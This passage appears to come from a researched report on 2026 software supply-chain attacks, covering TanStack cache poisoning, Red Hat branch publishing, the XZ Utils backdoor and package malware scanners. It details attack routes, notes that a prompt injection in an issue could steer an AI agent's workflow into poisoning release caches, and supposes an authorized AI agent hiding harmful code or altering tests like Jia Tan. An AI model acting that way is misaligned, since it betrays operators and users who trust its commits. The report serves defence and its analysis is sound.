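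Unsafe triggers such as TanStack's are outside SLSA's scope, and an attacker can use them to steal publishing credentials. With a stolen npm token, the attacker could have uploaded malware without using the release build. But those uploads would have lacked TanStack's usual provenance, so a rule like pnpm's could have blocked them. Build isolation therefore makes the other provenance checks more useful, because it forces some attackers to publish without the usual provenance.

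SLSA also suggests independent rebuilding, in which another party builds the same source on its own machines and compares the result with the published package. This would have exposed the TanStack malware, since a clean build of `main` would not have contained it. But the comparison works well only if the project's builds are reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same files.

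### Two failed runs that published packages

The one irregularity in the public records was that npm had received packages from both release runs even though the runs had failed. SLSA says that an alert for this combination would have detected the attack within minutes, but that standard tools for verifying provenance don't check whether a run succeeded.

The registry could not have used such a check to refuse the uploads, because neither run had a result yet. npm recorded the first batch at 19:20:39, eight seconds before its run ended, and the second batch six seconds before the other run ended. A monitor could have raised an alarm seconds later, in time for many users but not all.

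Legitimate projects would also sometimes trigger this alarm, for example when a workflow publishes a package and then fails to post the announcement. An attacker could avoid it by not breaking the tests. Linsley considers the broken tests a lucky accident that made the attack easier to detect, although none of the accounts describes anyone discovering it through the failed runs.

According to the postmortem, one problem is that nobody reviews individual releases once a project has set up trusted publishing. It suggests that tools could detect uploads from an unexpected step of a workflow. npm's staged publishing would have been a simpler safeguard, because a maintainer who saw dozens of new versions waiting for approval after a failed run would have had good reason to reject them.

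### How researchers found the packages

The contents of the packages made the attack obvious. Kurmi compared a clean version of one package with a malicious one:

| | Clean version, 1.166.42 | Malicious version, 1.166.48 |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 101 | 124 |
| Unpacked size | 0.87 MB | 3.21 MB |
| Extra script in the top folder | None | 2.3 MB of scrambled code on a single line |
| Optional dependency on a Git commit | None | One, from the attacker's copy of the repository |
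| Publisher | GitHub Actions, trusted publisher | The same |

The added dependency came from a commit in the attacker's fork, but its address appeared to point to TanStack's own repository. GitHub stores the commits of a repository and its forks (copies that other users make) together, so the attacker's commit was available under TanStack's name. The large script was also missing from the package's list of files to include, which suggested that the archive hadn't come from the normal build.

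StepSecurity's scanner flagged this version within minutes of its release. *TanStack npm Packages Compromised* (Kurmi, 2026) lists the signals, none of which involved provenance: heavily scrambled code, an unusual script in the top folder, an installation step fetched from a Git address, and text typical of credential-stealing programs. Snyk reports that automated analysis flagged all 84 versions within six minutes of publication.

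The public warning came later, in a GitHub issue that the postmortem dates to about 19:50. That is 30 minutes after the first batch and 24 minutes after the second, so the postmortem's figure of 20 minutes is slightly too low. Its summary credits Kurmi with the discovery, but its timeline names a researcher with the username carlini as the one who opened the issue. The copy of the issue in traeai's *TanStack NPM Packages Compromised* shows that Kurmi opened it and carlini confirmed the report in the first reply. Carlini had independently told npm a few minutes earlier.

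Carlini had noticed that anyone could find affected packages by searching npm's public records for the malicious dependency, and had listed 14 this way. The publication record also helped with the diagnosis, as it had for Ultralytics. It listed the project's trusted publisher, so carlini concluded that the workflow was compromised and that replacing npm tokens would probably not stop further releases. Another user pointed out the strange pull request that had ended up with no changes. By 21:30, TanStack had traced the attack to the cache, deleted all its caches and repaired the measuring workflow.

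Removing the packages was harder because npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a version that other packages depend on, and nearly all of the affected packages had dependents. TanStack could only add deprecation warnings, starting at about 21:00, and ask npm to delete the files. According to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*, npm deleted them later that evening.

### A warning from the workflow files

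The security firm Lupin & Holmes says its tool Depi mapped the whole attack path on April 16, 25 days before the attack (Carta, 2026, *TanStack Compromised*). Depi analyzed TanStack's public workflow files and found that one workflow ran outsiders' code and shared a cache with another that could publish packages. The firm says it alerted every client that used the affected packages and advised them to stay on fixed versions.

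The firm made this claim only after the attack, and the article doesn't mention any warning to TanStack. The article also says the attacker opened the pull request at about 19:14, more than eight hours after the actual time, and undercounts the malicious TanStack versions as ten.

Even so, the claim is plausible. Adnan Khan had publicly described this kind of cache poisoning in 2024, and the dangerous combination was visible in two files. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* notes that CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner, has a query for such workflows, but does not say that the query would have caught TanStack's.

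This kind of analysis applies content review to the release process instead of the package. It can't identify which release is malicious or predict whether an attack will happen, but it can show users that a project's provenance deserves less trust than a valid signature suggests, and show maintainers what to fix. According to heise's *After cyberattacks*, TanStack later admitted that it had been careless, because GitHub had warned about this trigger for years. TanStack removed the trigger from its automated builds, turned off its build caches and planned to require an automated check of its workflows.

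### The worm, OpenAI and Grafana Labs

The TanStack malware was a worm. It stole credentials from the computers that installed it, looked for other packages the victim could publish, and released infected versions of those too. It was part of a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud, which had started in April with packages related to the software company SAP, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. StepSecurity attributes the campaign to a group called TeamPCP. Snyk holds the same group responsible for the March attack on the Trivy scanner.

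Snyk counts 373 malicious versions of 169 packages in the May wave, including packages from the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath. It says these later victims' packages also appeared to have valid provenance, because the worm could "forge" attestations. "Forge" is misleading, because the certificates were genuine and the worm could get one only when it ran inside a suitable workflow. Any release it published from a developer's laptop with a stolen npm token should have lacked valid provenance.

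The malware also changed Claude Code's settings so that it would run again whenever the developer started a session. Uninstalling the package did not remove the malware. A developer could therefore have kept using a legitimate agent, under the correct account, on a computer the attacker controlled.

At OpenAI, the malware infected two employees' devices and stole a limited amount of credential material from internal code repositories. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no evidence that the attacker accessed user data or altered its software. But the repositories contained the certificates that identify OpenAI's apps as genuine. OpenAI replaced the certificates, and its Mac users had to update their apps by June 12.

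After the axios attack, OpenAI had started to introduce a minimum age for new packages and software to validate their provenance. OpenAI says the new configuration would have prevented the download, but the two devices had not received it yet. The minimum age would have blocked the malicious versions, since npm removed them the same day, but a provenance check would presumably have accepted them.

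Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was infected at 19:21, within a minute of the first batch. It replaced the credentials it believed the malware had stolen but missed one. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says that an attacker used this credential to copy all of the company's repositories, then demanded a ransom, which the company refused to pay. It found no changes to its published code, but had to scan 1,200 repositories for signs of tampering and carry out thousands of reviews to establish this.

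### GitHub's restriction on cache writes

GitHub changed two of the defaults that had made the attack possible. On June 18, GitHub (2026) released a version of its standard tool for fetching code that blocks common ways of loading an outsider's proposed code into a privileged workflow, though projects can opt out.

The other change, described in GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), followed on June 26. A workflow that runs in the context of the main branch can now read that branch's cache but not write to it if someone other than a collaborator can trigger the workflow. If it tries to write, GitHub logs a warning and the job continues. Workflows started by a push to the main branch, by a schedule or by hand can still write to the cache.

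This closes the route the attacker used at TanStack. Under GitHub's two conditions, it should also close the likely route at Cline, where anyone could start the AI agent's workflow by opening an issue. GitHub had listed AI-agent workflows among those that could write to the shared cache while handling untrusted input.

However, the restriction depends on what starts a workflow, not on what the workflow reads. An agent scheduled to work through new issues every night can still write to the cache. If an issue contains a prompt injection, the agent could pass altered files to a release job much as before. trackr.live makes the general point that an outsider may still be able to influence a trusted workflow through its input. It adds that GitHub's audit log doesn't record who creates a cache entry, which makes such an attack hard to trace. Workflows with write access still share a cache with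 release jobs, so the change alone doesn't provide the isolation that Level 3 requires.

Other changes protect users regardless of a package's provenance. GitHub says that since July, Dependabot has by default waited until a release is three days old before proposing a routine update. By default, version 12 of npm's installer turns off install scripts and dependencies fetched from Git addresses. The TanStack malware used both to run during installation.

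## Red Hat, June 2026: valid provenance from an unusual branch

TanStack's malicious releases came from `main`, as its normal ones did. Three weeks later, on June 1, 2026, an attacker published 96 malicious versions of 32 Red Hat npm packages. They too had valid provenance from the right repositories and workflow files, but it showed that they came from randomly named branches. Those branches existed for about a minute at most.

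The packages, whose names begin with `@redhat-cloud-services`, are parts of the web interface for Red Hat's cloud console. Wiz's *Miasma* (2026) puts their combined downloads at about 80,000 a week. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) reports that no Red Hat product contained a malicious version.

### Publishing without touching `main`

The attack began on May 29, when malware in an extension for the code editor VS Code compromised a GitHub account, according to Red Hat. The account could create branches, but changes to `main` had to go through a reviewed pull request. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains why this protection held and still didn't help:

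1. The attacker pushed a new branch, such as `oidc-4d5900f3`, with a malicious script and a workflow file that had the same name as the project's release workflow.
2. GitHub follows the workflow file on the branch that someone pushes. The attacker's version ran on a push to any branch, so it started at once, before anyone could review it.
3. The job requested an identity token from GitHub and exchanged it at npm for permission to publish.
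4. The script downloaded each legitimate package, added malware and an install script, and published the result with provenance. Meanwhile, the attacker deleted the branch.

The attacker did this in three repositories, whose release workflows were called `ci.yml`, `ci.yaml` and `release.yml`, and matched the name each time.

The first branches appeared at 10:53 UTC. By 13:00 npm had removed most of the malicious versions, but this did not cut off the stolen account, so the attacker was able to publish more at about 13:45 and 14:22. Two more bursts of branches followed, the last at about 20:22, although all the known malicious releases come from the first three bursts. Microsoft (2026) reports that npm added protections against unauthorized publishing under Red Hat's name, which may be why the later attempts failed.

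The attacker also used the account to add malware to developers' ordinary working branches. Settings files on those branches would run the malware when someone opened the folder in VS Code or started a Claude Code session in it. A developer could be infected without installing any of the npm packages, and registry checks would not have detected it.

### A normal attestation beside a malicious one

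SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"* (2026) compares the provenance of two consecutive versions of one package, `patch-client`:

| Record | 4.0.3, clean | 4.0.4, malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | `RedHatInsights/javascript-clients` | The same |
| Workflow file | `.github/workflows/ci.yml` | The same |
| Event that started the run | A push | The same |
| Branch | `refs/heads/main` | `refs/heads/oidc-4d5900f3` |
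| Commit | On the protected branch | `608d011`, unsigned and on no branch that still exists |

The attacker's workflow file had the same name as the real one but different contents. The real workflow ran only on pushes to `main`. Because the attestation records the commit, SafeDep could retrieve the attacker's version and see that the attacker had replaced the entire workflow with a single publishing job.

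The push was also unusual because the commit carried a Red Hat engineer's name, whereas automated accounts normally pushed to these repositories. An author's name is weak evidence of who pushed a commit, but GitHub's activity log records which account was logged in, and BoostSecurity found the pushes recorded under a real maintainer's account.

The package's contents were suspicious on their own. Its main file had grown from 8 KB to 4.3 MB and no longer contained the package's own functions. Prabhu (2026), in *Multiple redhat-cloud-services npm Packages compromised*, also points to the file's size and the new install script. A scanner that searched for exact copies of a known malicious file would have been less effective, because the malware encrypted itself differently for each infection.

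None of these reports credits the unusual branch with exposing the attack. The npm command for checking attestations would have reported the malicious versions as verified.

### The rule that would have refused it

A rule that accepted `patch-client` only from this repository, this workflow file and `refs/heads/main` would have refused 4.0.4. pnpm's no-downgrade rule would have accepted it, as it would have accepted TanStack's malicious releases. A user's package manager could infer the expected branch from earlier releases, but such checks raise false alarms for about half of npm packages. The project's maintainers know which branches they release from, so they are better placed to set the rule.

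npm has no setting for the branch, and BoostSecurity notes that PyPI doesn't either. Both let a project name a GitHub environment, which is a set of conditions that a job must meet before it can run. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* (2026) describes the two steps. On npm, the maintainer enters an environment name, such as `release`, and npm then accepts only tokens from jobs in that environment. On GitHub, the maintainer creates the environment and allows only `main` or the project's release tags to use it.

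The restriction on GitHub is necessary because an attacker who writes their own workflow file can add a line that names the environment. With the restriction in place, GitHub would have refused the environment to a job on `oidc-4d5900f3`, and npm would have rejected the upload.

BoostSecurity infers that Red Hat's packages had no such restriction, because releases from arbitrary branches succeeded. It had not seen the settings themselves.

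### Why few projects restrict the branch

The environment field is optional, and releases work normally when it is blank, but anyone who can push a branch can then publish. A maintainer who has replaced a stored token with trusted publishing may reasonably think that no more setup is needed. Adnan Khan told BoostSecurity that the feature "just turns GitHub PATs into the new npm token", referring to the personal access tokens that developers use to log in to GitHub.

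Arrange Act Assert estimates that the change takes about five minutes per package, or nearly three hours for Red Hat's 32 packages. npm's bulk tools could reduce this time. npm doesn't check the settings when a maintainer saves them, so a mistake appears only when the next release fails. Projects that maintain several version lines must also list every branch they publish from and keep the list up to date.

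An attacker who takes over the account that controls the rule can also remove it. Attackers used the same branch trick against other npm projects in June, but Arrange Act Assert reports that some with more access removed the protection on `main` and pushed to it directly. An environment can require approval from a second person, which would help if the attacker couldn't remove that requirement too, but someone who maintains a project alone has no second person to ask. The blog suggests keeping administrative rights on a separate account that isn't used for daily work, which limits what an attacker can do with the everyday account.

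BoostSecurity wants registries to let maintainers name a branch directly and to treat a release from an unprotected branch as a warning. It concedes that these changes wouldn't fully protect a project with one maintainer, because an attacker with that person's account could still reach `main`. They would at least force the attacker to leave a more visible trail there.

### August: a comment that started a release

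On August 28, an attacker published ten malicious versions of `@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen` without needing a stolen account. The package is a code-generation tool with about 671,000 downloads a month. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that all ten versions had valid provenance.

The project's release workflow ran when a maintainer pushed a version tag or when someone commented `npm publish` on a pull request. The comment trigger let maintainers publish a test version of a proposed change. According to SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026), the workflow never checked who had written the comment. It fetched the proposed code and installed its dependencies, and the installation ran the attacker's install script in a job that could request a publishing token.

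When a comment starts a workflow, GitHub runs it on the project's default branch, so the attestations presumably named that branch. The project's normal releases came from version tags. An environment open only to version tags would have stopped this attack, while one open only to `main` would have stopped the Red Hat attack but not this one. A tag-only rule would also have blocked the maintainers' test versions. They could have avoided this by requiring a tag only for stable releases, since the workflow gave test versions a distinctive number beginning with 0.0.0.

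A researcher publicly reported the malware 18 minutes after the first version appeared. The attacker began a second wave 45 seconds later. The maintainer removed the comment trigger at 22:50 UTC, and the malicious versions were gone from npm by about 23:11, a little over three hours after the first upload. As in the Red Hat attack, the contents were conspicuous. One clean version was 232 KB, and a malicious successor was 6.4 MB, nearly all of it in a one-line file.

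### GHAPPIER: a different package

In September, the press reported that malware called GHAPPIER also had valid npm provenance, but in a different package, `@dforge-core/dforge-mcp`. This package is an MCP server, a program that gives AI models access to tools and data. The security company CloudSEK also found the malware in at least 65 public repositories. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) summarizes CloudSEK's findings.

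On September 9, someone used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes. They could push directly to `main`, so they didn't need a temporary branch. They first changed three lines of the release workflow so that any push to `main` would start it. Fourteen minutes later, they rewrote the workflow to publish without human involvement. The first malicious release didn't install properly, but the next, 0.2.21, was the latest version for almost 36 minutes.

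A rule that required the right repository, workflow file and branch would have accepted this release. The anomaly was in the workflow's history, which showed that someone had changed the release trigger shortly before the release. CloudSEK recommends an alert for such changes. Most projects presumably change their release triggers rarely, so the alerts might be tolerable. But here a maintainer would have had only 14 minutes to react before the workflow could publish.

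The malware ran when someone started the server, not when they installed it. Blocking install scripts would not have stopped it, and a test that only installed the package would not have detected it.

### What GitHub and npm changed

On July 28, GitHub published an overview of the protections it had added since March. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) describes each one and notes that all had already been released.

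The most relevant control is staged publishing, which became generally available on May 22, ten days before the Red Hat attack. New versions wait in a queue until a maintainer approves them, and the workflow's identity token cannot be used for that approval. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends limiting a trusted publisher to staging. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the workflow can publish directly.

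This limit has been the default for trusted publishers created since September 3, but older ones keep their previous settings. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) announces the same option for projects that still use stored tokens. npm plans to require a second factor for direct publishing with tokens starting in January 2027. Someone who steals a stage-only token could still make an old version with a known flaw the default for users.

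The table shows which attacks each change would have stopped if it had been in force. The changes in the last two rows protect users after a malicious release is public.

| Change | Red Hat | openapi-react-query-codegen | dforge-mcp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged publishing, with direct publishing turned off | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Organization-wide limits on who and what can start a workflow | Unlikely, as the account could push | Yes, if they excluded outsiders' comments | Unlikely, as the account could push |
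| Block on fetching outsiders' code in privileged workflows | No | No | No |
| 72-hour freeze on important npm accounts after a change of e-mail address | No | No | No |
| npm 12's block on install scripts | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Dependabot's three-day delay | Yes, for its updates | Yes, for its updates | Yes, for its updates |

The restriction on cache writes, which closes the route used at TanStack, would have made no difference to these three attacks.

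The block on fetching outsiders' code didn't stop the August attack because the vulnerable workflow was started by comments and fetched code with ordinary git commands. GitHub had warned in June that the block covered neither case.

npm 12's effect on that attack is unclear because the malware could also start through a file that npm uses to compile packages. SafeDep claims that this works even when install scripts are disabled. npm normally treats that compilation as an install script, so the claim is doubtful.

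The account freeze would have been more useful against the axios attacker, who had changed the maintainer's e-mail address. It would have delayed the releases, provided npm considered the account important enough to freeze.

Staged publishing does best because it doesn't depend on recognizing a suspicious branch or workflow. An attacker with a stolen GitHub account would also need the maintainer's npm login and second factor. But the approval doesn't have to come from a second person. BoostSecurity suggested, without evidence, that malware on the Red Hat developer's computer might also have been capturing two-factor prompts. If so, and if the same developer approved releases, the attacker might have been able to approve them too.

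Some developers quoted by InfoQ would prefer that authors sign packages with their own keys, as Linux distributions do. This could have stopped the Red Hat releases if the key was not on the infected computer. Another commenter replied that a compromised build system would also sign malicious packages, and said the distributions are safe because fewer people can publish and users get updates after a delay. InfoQ itself criticizes GitHub for automatically applying only the moderate changes and leaving staged and trusted publishing optional.

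## XZ Utils, 2024: a backdoor from a trusted maintainer

Signing packages with a maintainer's own key protects users only if the maintainer is honest. In early 2024, two releases of XZ Utils, a set of compression tools used throughout Linux, contained a backdoor and had valid maintainer signatures. One of the project's two maintainers, who used the name Jia Tan, had signed them. As far as anyone knows, nobody had stolen Jia Tan's account or key.

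### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin had developed XZ Utils for years as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) dates Jia Tan's first patch to October 29, 2021. That patch and the ones that followed were harmless. From April 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand over the project. Collin replied that long-term mental health issues were part of the reason, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Cox thinks the complainers were probably invented, since many of their e-mail addresses appeared nowhere else online.

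By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could add code to the project directly, and in March 2023 they published their first release. Collin later reviewed Jia Tan's commits one by one for Tukaani, the project behind XZ Utils, and found nearly all of them sound apart from ordinary mistakes.

Some of the work prepared the attack. In June 2023, someone called Hans Jansen contributed code that used ifunc, a feature that lets a library choose between versions of a function when a program starts. The backdoor later used ifunc to take control. In July, Jia Tan asked Google's OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests open-source programs with automatically generated inputs, to turn ifunc off when testing XZ. A bot marked the request as ready to merge because Jia Tan was a registered contact for XZ and had contributed to it before (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024, *On the critical path to implant backdoors*). OSS-Fuzz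 quickly approved it.

### A payload in the repository, a trigger outside it

On February 23, 2024, Jia Tan added the payload to XZ's public Git repository, hidden in two compressed test files. The next day they released version 5.6.0 as a source archive they had put together themselves. It included an altered build script, `build-to-host.m4`, that was not in the repository. When a Linux distribution built the package, this script extracted the hidden code and linked it into liblzma, XZ's compression library.

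| | Payload | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Two binary test files | The build script `build-to-host.m4` |
| In the Git repository | Yes | No |
| In the archive GitHub generates automatically | Yes | No |
| In Jia Tan's release archive | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful without the other part | No | No |

The SSH server, which handles remote logins, indirectly loads liblzma on Debian, Fedora and some other distributions. The backdoor replaced a function that the server uses to check login keys. Anyone with the attacker's private key could then run commands on the server without logging in.

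Checking who had published the release would not have caught the backdoor. Collin's statement, *xz backdoor* (2024), confirms that Jia Tan created and signed both malicious archives, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Jia Tan was entitled to do so and had been publishing releases for almost a year.

Someone who read the source changes would have seen new test data, which a decompression library needs. A diff shows nothing readable for such files. The project's documentation had long described many of them as handmade, so a reviewer had no reason to expect source code for them. Otto Kekäläinen, a Debian developer who audited the package in *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, thinks another XZ developer might have noticed that the commit added test data but no test code. That clue is doubtful because, as Collin points out in his review, XZ's test script automatically tries every file of this kind.

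Another commit made Git ignore `build-to-host.m4`, which was also normal because standard tools generate a file with that name. A reviewer could have read both commits carefully without seeing the lines that connected them.

### How Andres Freund noticed

In March 2024, Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, was running performance tests and trying to keep other activity from disturbing the measurements. The SSH server was using a surprising amount of processor time on login attempts that failed immediately. Freund used a profiler to trace the time to liblzma, then remembered an odd memory warning that had appeared after a software update a few weeks earlier. In the discussion under LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024), Freund wrote that finding the backdoor "required a lot of coincidences".

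In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported that a failed login took 0.807 seconds with the backdoored library and 0.299 seconds without it. Most of the delay came from the backdoor searching the server's memory for the functions it needed.

Freund noticed this signal as a side effect on a running computer, much as users had noticed the Ultralytics and LiteLLM malware. He hadn't been examining XZ, and the signal didn't come from a provenance check or content review. Those became useful only once he suspected XZ. In *A backdoor in xz*, the commenter mdeslaur (2024) argued that the malicious script was easy to spot *because* the archive didn't match the repository. That may be true of the diagnosis, but the mismatch had been public for 33 days and nobody had reported it.

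A seven-day cooldown would therefore not have kept version 5.6.0 out. Most users never received the backdoor because their distributions adopt new versions slowly. According to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, the backdoor had reached some testing distributions and openSUSE Tumbleweed, which updates continuously.

### Building releases from the repository

The attack as Jia Tan carried it out would have failed if XZ had built its releases in an automated workflow, with provenance naming the source commit, and distributions had accepted only those releases. Distributions would have rejected Jia Tan's handmade archive, and the workflow's archive would have lacked the trigger.

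It would also have required distributions to change their practices. Lins and colleagues examined about 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing servers depend on. Only 10 used the archive generated automatically from the repository, while most of the others used a separately uploaded archive or another distribution channel.

In a Debian discussion, *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), Vincent Bernat doubted that using Git would have prevented the attack, because Jia Tan could have committed the trigger to the repository instead. Someone replied that developers are now more likely to build and test from the repository, so more people would have had a chance to notice something wrong.

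Jia Tan did get one piece of sabotage into the public source. Four days after releasing 5.6.0, they added a stray dot to a build file. The dot made a small test program fail to compile, so the build always treated Landlock, a Linux feature that limits what a program can access, as unavailable. Git lists Collin as the committer, and Cox suspects that Collin missed the dot. The trigger was a scrambled script, which is harder to overlook than one character, so it might have been caught. But if it had got through, the workflow would have built the backdoor and issued accurate provenance for it.

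### Comparing the archive with the repository

A distribution could also have kept using Jia Tan's archives and compared each one with the repository. The comparison would have listed `build-to-host.m4` among many legitimate differences. Kekäläinen ran this comparison on a clean later release, 5.8.1, and found dozens of added files, including a 26,434-line configuration script and a legitimate `build-to-host.m4`. Kekäläinen thought an expert might have spotted only one clue in the malicious copy, a version number of 30 where other packages had 3 or 5, and gave the verdict "Not detectable with reasonable effort".

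That verdict is fair for a person reading the files, but less so for a program, which could regenerate the build files with the standard tools and compare them with the ones in the archive. The malicious script would have stood out, although different versions of the tools would also cause harmless differences. A project can avoid these by making its archive reproducible, as the database project PostgreSQL has done, so that anyone can create an identical copy from the repository. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* argues that people could then spend their auditing time on the real source code.

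Jia Tan could have defeated the comparison in the same way, by committing the trigger. The archive and the repository would then have matched.

### Reproducible builds

If a project's builds are reproducible, independent rebuilding can expose a build server that secretly adds code, as the one in the SolarWinds attack did. *Reproducible Builds* (2021) explains that when several builders produce identical output, this is evidence that the program came from its published source.

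In the XZ attack, the source archive was malicious, so everyone who built from it under the same conditions would have produced the same backdoored library. In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian's testing version would no longer accept new packages that cannot be reproduced, or updates that make a package less reproducible. That rule alone would not have stopped XZ 5.6.0. One of Jia Tan's first patches had apparently fixed a reproducibility problem.

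*How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) proposes building the package twice, once from the maintainer's archive and once from the repository, and comparing the compiled libraries. Most of the archive's extra files don't affect the compiled library, so they don't show up as differences the way they would in a comparison of source files. Malka tried this on version 5.6.1 in NixOS, another Linux distribution, and the two libraries were identical, because the backdoor's trigger activated only when it detected a Debian or RPM package build and NixOS uses neither format. After Malka set a variable to imitate an RPM build, the libraries differed by 48 KB, and the one built from the archive contained extra functions belonging to the backdoor.

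Malka's method therefore works only if someone builds under the conditions the attacker chose. Debian or Fedora builds would have met those conditions automatically. But if Jia Tan had committed the trigger, both builds would have contained the backdoor, so they would have matched.

Weinberg (2024), in *GNU Coding Standards, automake, and the recent xz-utils backdoor*, suggests building once with the test files and once without them. This could have exposed the payload even if the trigger had been in Git, because test data should never change the finished library. Weinberg concedes that a determined attacker could detect the test environment and leave the backdoor out. Jia Tan could also have hidden the payload somewhere other than the test files.

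### A second reviewer

As a co-maintainer, Jia Tan could add code without anyone's approval, according to The Intercept (2024). The test files went into the main branch without a pull request. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) argues that review by several parties would have removed the reliance on one maintainer.

Under two-person review, as in SLSA's Source Level 4, Collin would have seen the test files, but they would have looked like plausible binary data from a colleague of two years. The trigger was not in any commit, so reviewing commits would not have revealed it. Reviewers at another project, libarchive, had also accepted a patch from Jia Tan in 2021 that replaced a safe printing function with a less secure one, though Lins and colleagues are unsure whether this was part of the plan.

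A reviewer could have insisted on seeing how the test files were made. Lins and colleagues recommend storing the commands that generate such files instead of the files themselves. Jia Tan seems to have anticipated questions about the files' origin. When replacing the two files for version 5.6.1, Jia Tan explained that the originals had used random data and that the new ones used a fixed seed so that others could reproduce them, but a request for the actual generator would have been harder to answer.

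Whoever was behind Jia Tan could perhaps have supplied the second reviewer too. If they also controlled the Hans Jansen identity, they could have spent another year or two earning Jansen the right to approve changes. Requiring maintainers to prove their legal identity would make this harder, but Lins and colleagues note that attackers can steal identities or bribe the people who hold them.

### Testing the compiled program

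These four safeguards all concern the source code or how it became a release. Researchers have also tried looking for backdoors in the finished program. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that runs a new version of a program on generated inputs for ten minutes. Lily raises an alarm if an input makes the new version request an unusual combination of services from the operating system and the old version doesn't do the same.

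The researchers tested Lily on 63 commits and releases with backdoors, most of them artificial. It caught the backdoor in 90% of runs on commits and 83% of runs on releases. It raised false alarms in 0.2% of runs on harmless commits and 4.3% of runs on harmless releases.

XZ was not among the programs tested, and it would have been a hard case. Its backdoor ran commands only for someone with the attacker's private key, so generated inputs could not trigger them. Kokkonis and colleagues acknowledge that such cryptographic checks can keep a backdoor inactive during testing. They also suggest that the hosting platform run Lily independently, because core maintainers can often skip a project's automated tests.

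An AI model has recognized the XZ backdoor in compiled code. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) compared liblzma from version 5.6.0 with an earlier version. One model summarized the changes, and the same model or another then used the summaries to classify the changes as malicious or benign. GPT-5 classified them as malicious whether it used its own summaries or those of the smaller GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini classified them as benign from its own summaries but malicious from GPT-5's. Experts had been publishing analyses of this backdoor for more than a year, so the models may have learned about it in training, and the result is weak evidence of how they would do on a new backdoor.

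### Jia Tan as a precedent for an AI agent

Jia Tan is the closest software precedent for an authorized AI agent that acts badly. Checking the account, permissions and signature would have revealed nothing wrong. Jia Tan had made useful contributions before, but they were no evidence that the next commit was safe. Jia Tan also knew how the project tested its code and had the authority to change those tests, as a capable agent with broad permissions might.

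But Jia Tan was an outsider who had to earn access, apparently with help from invented supporters who pressured a tired volunteer. An operator can give an agent the same access in minutes. Jia Tan also presumably intended harm from the start, whereas an agent might cause harm without any long-term plan, because of flawed training or a badly specified task. Such an agent might hide its work less carefully, though a capable one that tried to could be just as hard to catch.

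Jia Tan also prepared releases on a computer that nobody else could inspect, and could therefore add a file that reviewers never saw. An operator can prevent an agent from doing this by letting it propose commits but building every release on a separate computer. Any harmful code would then have to appear in the repository, where a reviewer has a chance to find it.

The operator can also record the agent's instructions and commands, but nobody outside the attack has comparable records for Jia Tan. An operator who becomes suspicious can give the same model the same task many times and compare what it writes.

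## Malware scanners for packages: detection and false alarms

Andres Freund found the XZ backdoor by chance, whereas scanners flagged the malware in the axios and TanStack attacks within minutes. Most accounts of such successes come from the companies that run the scanners, and these accounts don't show how many attacks a scanner misses or how many legitimate releases it flags. Researchers have measured both on packages from npm and PyPI. The best tools catch more than nine in ten malicious packages in a test collection, but scanners tend to do worse on a live registry. Few studies have tested them on malicious updates to trusted packages.

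### How a scanner reaches a verdict

Harmful and harmless packages call the same functions. The Node.js function that runs a shell command can start an ordinary build script or give an attacker control of the machine. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a gap between capability (what code can do) and intent (what it is for). Each kind of scanner uses a different method to infer intent.

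The simplest rules flag every use of a sensitive function. Stricter rules track how data moves through the program. Reading the computer's name is weak evidence of malware, but code that also packs the name into a message and sends it to an unfamiliar server looks like theft. GuardDog, an open-source scanner from the monitoring and security company Datadog, has rules of this kind. Other tools use machine learning to find patterns that separate past malware from harmless packages.

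Scanners can also run a package in isolation, compare it with its previous version, or use an AI model to evaluate the code or the results of the other methods.

### How one scanner caught node-ipc

Many scanners combine several of these methods. In May 2026, Datadog's system BewAIre caught a malicious release of node-ipc, a JavaScript library that lets programs exchange messages. Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, in *From single pull requests to full software packages*, describe the steps that a new release goes through:

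1. Every ten minutes, a crawler asks npm and PyPI for new releases and keeps those of packages that Datadog or its customers use.
2. The system downloads the new release and works out which version came before it, so that it can examine only the new code.
3. A cheap AI model checks whether anything looks suspicious. If not, the process ends. Datadog's cost estimates assume that this happens for 95% of packages.
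4. A stronger model investigates the rest. It receives the cheap model's verdict and a map of the package's files, and opens the files it wants to read.
5. Datadog's researchers check each malicious verdict by hand.

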